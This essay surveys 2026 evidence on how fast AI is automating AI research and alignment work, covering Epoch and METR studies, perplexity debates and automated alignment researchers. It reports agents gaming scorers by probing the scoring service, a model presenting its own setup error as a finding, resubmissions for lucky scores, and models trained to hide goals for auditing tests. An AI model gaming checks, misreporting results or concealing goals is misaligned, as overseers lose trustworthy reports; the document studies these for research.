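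*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, both averaging 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82 percent for Fable 5.2 and 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

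The gap between the two leaders in November is surprising because they had roughly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. Their predecessors' scores had also been close. The index therefore matched the tie in October but not the 17-point difference in November.

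The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. They also tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it crammed in too much information despite having many examples to follow.

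GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and produced data, so a test of coding alone could have missed the error.

### Lagging score or missing ability

One explanation for these failures is that a model must get everything right to pass, as in the ten-step task described earlier. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently, a model with an average score of 65 percent will meet all ten about 1 percent of the time, and one with an average score of 82 percent will do so about 14 percent of the time. If this explanation is right, many of Epoch's tasks could become automatable within a short period.

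Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

Costs could also start to fall before any model passes. The break-even formula assumes that people redo failed work from scratch, but they may be able to repair it for a fraction f of the full cost H. Trying the machine first then costs

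a + r + (1 − p)fH.

In the earlier example, H was $1,000 and an attempt with its check cost $250. Even if the machine never meets the full standard (p = 0), using it saves money when f is below 0.75. If repairs take 40 percent of the usual work (f = 0.4), the total is $650. Someone who tracked only the number of tasks passed would see no progress, although the cost had fallen by 35 percent.

Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, so more than 35 percent of the work may remain after a score of 65 percent. Mistakes can also take a lot of work to find. To catch GPT-6 Astra's error, a reviewer had to question the experiment's setup as well as its conclusions.

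The other explanation is that models lack an ability that the remaining requirements depend on, such as recognising which result matters. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that cannot tell good work from bad gains little from making 20 attempts, because it may not choose the best one. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations also fits this explanation.

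Researchers could help settle the question by publishing scores for each requirement over several generations of models. If the scores for judgment rise steadily, the pass rate is a lagging metric. If they stay near zero while coding scores improve, the models lack something needed for judgment. Researchers could also have people pick the best of many attempts, since a good result among them would show that the model can produce one but not recognise it.

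The evidence so far suggests that scores lag behind what AI can do in coding and routine analysis. AI seems more likely to lack the ability to choose questions and interpret results, but two rounds of tests a month apart are too few to show whether that ability is improving.

### Perplexity as a smoother measure

Forecasting would be easier if one smooth measure underlay all these scores. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should use it to compare their models.

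During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity falls with every small improvement in prediction, which avoids the problem of all-or-nothing scoring.

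OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Yet OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time. Most of the gains came after pretraining, when reinforcement learning taught models to reason through problems and write code. A forecaster inside OpenAI who relied on perplexity alone would have seen little of this progress.

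Anthropic's chief science officer made this objection in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and published Anthropic's loss curve. But Kaplan also gave examples of models with similar losses and very different abilities. The figures below, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, compare pretraining loss with AECI, a capability index.

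| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason, were more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki wanted developers to use perplexity for safety as well as measurement. They would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that developers could shift a model's perplexity by changing how they train or test it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, including overall capability and how much AI speeds up AI research.

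In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity and release date together explained 90 percent of the variation in their scores on Epoch's index. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. This suggests that about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in perplexity, although the uncertainty range is 35 to 75 percent and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may differ.

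The sharp change in early 2026 is also open to question. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, who analysed METR's early data, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited. Critics suggested that testing on code favours recent models, which developers train more heavily on code. Ivanov got about the same results for code and ordinary web text, which weakens that objection.

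Even with an accurate measure of general ability, a forecaster would not know when a particular task will become automatable. Du and colleagues found the loss thresholds described earlier only by training models with losses above and below them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. To forecast from OpenAI's curve when experiment design will be automated, someone would need to know the level at which models can design experiments well enough, and no model has yet reached Epoch's standard for that work.

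## What measurements inside AI companies show about research speed

Forecasters need data from inside a company to learn how much AI speeds up its research. Several companies published such data in 2026, and the figures conflict. Anthropic reports that Claude, its model, writes nearly all of the company's code, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI also wrote most of its code, but that its progress had not sped up significantly.

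### Which measures should move first

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They call tests on research tasks a leading indicator, but warn that many of the other measures lag because they record automation that has already happened. They do not rank these other measures by timing, but how companies adopt new tools suggests an order. Researchers notice that a tool helps before they change how they work, they hand over small jobs before whole projects, and managers adjust budgets later still. The table follows that order and includes the share of work led by AI, which Anthropic has started to publish.

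| Measure, earliest first | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on research tasks | What AI can do alone | Real projects have vaguer goals and slower feedback |
| Staff surveys | How much time researchers think AI saves them | People misjudge their own speed |
| Time allocation | Hours spent on coding, experiments and reviewing AI's work | Hours reveal little about the quality of the work |
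| Share of work led by AI | How much of the research AI directs | Depends on how the company divides and weighs the work |
| Computing's share of research spending | Money spent on machines compared with people | Also rises when chips cost more or training runs grow |
| Overall progress | How fast new models improve | Combines AI's help with hiring, computing power and luck |

How researchers spend their time could be good evidence of automation, since a researcher who used to write code and now mostly reviews it has handed over a task. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring this with software that classifies what is on researchers' screens, but companies would still have to build it and deal with the privacy concerns.

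Spending is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because computing's share of it can rise without any automation. If a company spends $70 million on computing and $30 million on staff, computing's share is 70 percent. If computing then becomes 50 percent more expensive and nothing else changes, the share rises to 78 percent. The number of researchers is also a poor guide to automation. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable until AI can do all of it, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it needs far fewer people.

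They also warn that progress may not rise in step with automation. One remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, could limit the pace. Automating that task might greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures.

The same data can therefore support opposite forecasts. If AI does 90 percent of the work and progress is steady, one forecaster may conclude that people will remain a bottleneck, while another may expect a surge when AI takes over the last 10 percent. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner et al., 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this kind of disagreement at an expert workshop. The participants made different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data might not settle their disagreements.

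### Anthropic's figures for code and research work

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The filing also states that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

These figures measure the amount of code, which is only one input to research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers work, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A comment on Kwa's post considers the limiting case where coding takes no time. If engineers had been spending half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needed the two in fixed proportions, they could then finish twice as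 many projects, and code output would double.

A 45-fold increase is far above that limit, so Anthropic's engineers can't simply be doing the same mix of work faster. They must be using much more code per project, or trying many ideas they would once have skipped. The extra code may be valuable, but it is probably worth less per line than the code they would have written anyway.

In September Anthropic also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its research that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February.

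Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. That is a reason for caution, because Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own output to better human work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

Even an accurate measure of the share of work led by AI would not show how much faster research goes. If people do as much as before and all the AI-led work is extra, total work has risen by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If Claude has only taken over projects that people would have led, total work may not have risen at all. The true factor could also be above 1.35, since Claude helps with projects that people lead.

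### Staff estimates of their own speed

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR had already criticised a more formal staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review of that report, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing was problematic. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended publishing other evidence that would give earlier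 warning.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the most detailed outside study of research speed at an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than 11 weeks between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let its staff use Anthropic's models for free, mainly for data analysis.

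Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
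| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The range in the second row is so wide partly because ability has no natural unit. An index like this estimates both the models' ability and the tests' difficulty from the same scores. Different assumptions about task difficulty stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which changes how fast the models appear to have improved recently. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in the models' scores.

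METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The measured speed-up also depends on how fast progress was during the comparison period. Epoch AI dated an industry-wide acceleration to 2024, so the field was already progressing quickly for much of that period. But Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, in which case some of its speed-up was a return to normal.

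Including unreleased models also affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the internal models makes a lasting change of pace more likely, and raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. METR dated internal models by when most employees got access to them. Forecasters who rely on release dates learn of each advance late and miss models that a company never releases.

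METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the rate of progress has doubled, this means Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. But METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

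Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

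Press summaries left out some of the qualifications. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show how much faster models are improving at work such as choosing research questions, where they were weak in Epoch AI's tests.

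In a test closer to that kind of work, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved at most 15 percent of the paper's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covers only one technique so far, but its result fits METR's finding that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that this might change soon.

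### When Anthropic reported a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had passed that level. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold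 by mid-July.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. The filing is therefore not separate evidence that progress has already doubled. Reporting only whether a threshold has been met can also hide information, because "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both a factor of 1.1 and a factor of 1.97.

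### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, shows how a doubling of overall progress might be consistent with a 12-fold gain in personal speed.

A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training software uses that power. Multiplying the two gives what researchers call effective compute. Because they multiply, their growth rates add. If better software supplied a share s of the old growth rate, and computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total rate requires software to improve

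(1 + s)/s

times as fast as before. This is 3 if software supplied half of the old growth, and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that progress in software depends equally on researchers' work L and computing power for experiments C, in the form

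software progress = √(L × C).

With C unchanged, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work from researchers. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers would need to do roughly 10 times as much work as today.

This is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because the poll was informal and Cotra's result depends heavily on the square root. If researchers' work mattered more than computing power, a smaller increase in their speed would be enough.

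### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model ability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment in the organisation. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

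AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic shows signs of a large acceleration, so the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to research speed. The 88 percent figure is more useful because it measures how often people still had to take part, though their contribution could range from one sentence of advice to a day of work.

In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its successors. The interview also appeared in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* ("DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves") (Morris, 2026).

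The two accounts may be compatible. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year, but would now rise by only 7 without AI because ideas have become harder to find. If AI adds 3 points, the index still rises by 10 points a year, and AI accounts for 30 percent of the gain. AI would then be a major factor in progress, even though progress was no faster than before. Alternatively, the company may have changed its view during November, or its chief may have been describing more frequent releases, which need not mean faster growth in ability. The company has not published figures that would distinguish these explanations.

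### METR's developer trials

Unlike trends inside a company, a randomised trial can show what would have happened without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 that measured uplift, the change in people's speed or output caused by access to AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, so the two groups of tasks differed only by chance. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the coding program Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

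Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24 percent, and after finishing, they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent.

The trial gives a strong reason to doubt staff surveys, including the 12-fold estimate at Anthropic. But it covered developers who knew their projects extremely well, so the AI of the time could add little to what they knew. The result may not have applied to people working on unfamiliar code, even in 2025.

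METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) gave the early results in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design*. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new participants needed 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

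METR considered these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have discouraged others.

Such a trial is likely to miss the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Suppose a developer has 100 two-hour tasks, and AI cuts half of them to 30 minutes but doesn't help with the rest. AI would reduce the total from 200 hours to 125. If the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no benefit. A trial can therefore keep showing little uplift while AI becomes more useful.

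METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that some developers now run several AI agents at once and work on something else while they wait, which makes the time spent on one task hard to define. METR still concluded that newer models probably speed developers up more than early 2025 models did.

Such trials also become outdated quickly because recruiting people, collecting data and analysing results takes months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow fourfold during an eight-month trial. The 2025 result was good evidence about the tools developers were using at the time, but a forecaster who cites it as evidence about late 2026 is relying on data about models several generations old.

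### Computing power as the limit

Some economists and AI researchers argue that the slow measures are right because researchers' work is not the main constraint. Ideas for better models have to be tested, and AI that produces ideas faster does not by itself supply more chips for testing them. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that automating AI research would by itself speed up AI progress, as Chan and colleagues note.

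The dispute is largely about how well extra work can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If work and computing power matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research output is

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The next table shows what happens if L increases while C stays fixed. Cotra's square-root formula is the case in which σ = 1.

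| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times as much work | Output with unlimited work |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The basic model gave 2.58, which means extra labor could make up for a shortage of chips quite well. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the leading models, gave −0.10, or effectively zero. The same data are therefore consistent with either a large acceleration of research or none, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

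Small experiments can understate the value of a new idea. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer used computing power 6.3 times as efficiently as the LSTM in small training runs, but 26 times as efficiently in runs 30 times larger. A laboratory that tested only at the small scale would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage. Other ideas might show no advantage until the runs are too expensive to repeat often.

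METR's assessment is the best available reply to the argument that computing power is the limit. If the elasticity σ were 0.5, even unlimited work could not raise output more than twofold, so software could not improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast without more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic's overall progress doubled, mostly because of AI, the elasticity is probably above 0.5. But METR ruled out only faster growth in computing power for training. If Anthropic greatly increased the computing power it used for experiments, a low elasticity could still be correct.

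The bottleneck may also move from researchers' time to chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had let them try far more. Researchers' time was limiting the work then, so saving it helped a lot. As experiments become easier to write, researchers will want to run more of them on the same chips, and saving more of their time may help less.

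*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders do not know whether METR expects computing power to become a constraint after that year.

### Review time and adoption

Even with plenty of computing power, people have to decide whether AI's work is good enough to use. To become 12 times as fast at a job that used to take eight hours, a researcher can spend at most 40 minutes assigning and checking it. That may be enough for code that comes with good tests, but it is unlikely to be enough for an experiment whose setup could contain a subtle mistake, especially if, as Owen and Bye warn, AI claims to have succeeded when it has not.

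Companies can save time by reviewing less, which would make research look faster at first. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to record how many defects they find in AI's work, how serious the defects are, and how long they take to find. If output rises while staff find more serious defects after the work is in use, part of the apparent gain comes from leaving checks unfinished.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a broader case for slow change. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so better models can appear long before they change how most people work. Organisations have to redesign jobs and learn where a tool fails, and they have good reasons to wait where mistakes are dangerous.

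The argument that adoption takes decades is stronger for the wider economy than for AI companies. Anthropic's staff can use a model before its release, know its weaknesses well, and do not need a customer's approval to change how they work. AI-led research there rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. Even if the exact figures are unreliable, that rise is hard to reconcile with such slow adoption.

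Other sciences depend more on physical work than AI research does. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI a lot but got less help from it in the laboratory. Faster research at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that biology or chemistry will soon speed up as much.

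## Whether alignment research can be measured in the same way

Alignment research does not need a wet laboratory and uses much the same code and chips as other AI research, so tools that speed up one might speed up the other. The main difference is in checking the results. Researchers can give a model mathematics problems to see whether a training method made it better at mathematics, but they cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious damage to see whether it would, so they rely on indirect tests.

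AI agents have already beaten human researchers, at low cost, on alignment problems that can be scored automatically. Much less is known about how well agents make the judgments that decide whether a model is safe. In several experiments, a good score also meant less than it seemed to.

### Tasks with and without a trusted score

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute separate crisp research tasks, which have a clear standard of success, from fuzzy ones, which do not. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. The problem is the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has many of them.

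| Task | Source of the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a training method on a fixed test | Software that knows the right answers | The method may suit only that test |
| Finding a planted fault in a model | The people who planted it | Natural faults may be harder to find |
| Labelling a network's internal features | Experts' labels, or another model's predictions | Both can be wrong |
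| Choosing what to test | None | |
| Judging whether a result will hold for stronger models | None until those models exist | |
| Deciding from all the evidence whether a model is safe | None before the model is in use | |

The break-even point shows why this division matters for costs. Suppose again that a person does a task for $1,000 and a machine's attempt costs $50. The table compares a task that software can check for $20 with one that takes $850 of a researcher's time to check.

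| Machine's success rate | Expected cost with a $20 check | Expected cost with an $850 check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $570 | $1,400 |
| 90% | $170 | $1,000 |
| 100% | $70 | $900 |

With the expensive check, a machine that succeeds 90 percent of the time saves nothing, and a perfect one saves only 10 percent. Errors that the check misses would add to these costs, and in alignment research a missed error could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

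### Training a strong model from a weak one's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success as

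performance gap recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 65 percent, the student has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents, which devised and ran their own experiments and shared their findings, recovered 0.97 within five days, about four times as much. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid in a later study, their week would have cost $16,800,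 about as much as the agents' work.

The gains only partly carried over. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were worse there. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been due to chance. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out Sonnet 4's own preferences.

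The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student. They also extracted answers from the scoring service by changing the prediction for one example and checking whether the score rose.

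Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating, but none of them predicted these exploits. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Because the agents could submit without limit, the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high even where they did not cheat on purpose.

### Correcting ten common faults

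*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which agents were asked to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

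The scoring was more careful than in the earlier experiment. For each fault, the agents had to improve results on three to five public tests at once. The researchers measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that the agents closed on each test, and the score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53 percent. The researchers also kept one test hidden from the agents. The variety of tests mattered because methods that agents tuned on a single test did not generalise.

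For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method improved the result on the hidden test. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They usually did better in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour from another.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each in model use, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day at $150 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of the graphics processors and of the people who selected and checked the tests.

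The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

The deception results in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* show how much the choice of baseline matters. The agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six researchers' methods averaged 20 percent. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

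The experiment also included a check that rejected methods if they clearly harmed a model's general ability. All ten winning methods passed, but the pass results alone don't show that all ten lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The test had only 200 questions, so a method failed only if the score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

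An AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the winning methods involved confirmed cheating. The true rate could be higher, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment had a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and some 50 attempts, it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is a more encouraging sign of transfer than the Sonnet 4 result. But both the score the agent was improving and the final comparison came from Petri, so this part of the study lacked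 an independent test.

The paper version has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The change fits the evidence, because the agents could improve only what people could already measure. Zhang, Sleight and Benton had earlier built an agent, described in *A3* (2026), that reduced sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks, which are also well-known faults with existing tests.

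### Searching for planted faults

An auditor has to find faults that nobody has described in advance. To measure this skill, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditor finds it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three agents of this kind. One investigated a model trained to hide a goal and found the goal in 13 percent of runs. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42 percent. The second agent wrote tests for specific faults, and in 88 percent of runs its test distinguished models with the fault from models without it. The third uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced, and the score does not include that work.

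Human teams had played the hidden-goal game before, but a reliable human baseline is hard to get. People cannot play again once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader test built from 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to confess it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

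With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most useful tool raised the rate to 58 percent by having another AI model write many text openings for the target model to continue. Most of that gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour, where success rates exceeded 80 percent. The gain largely disappeared on models that had been trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The measured benefit of an auditing tool can therefore vary greatly between sets of planted faults.

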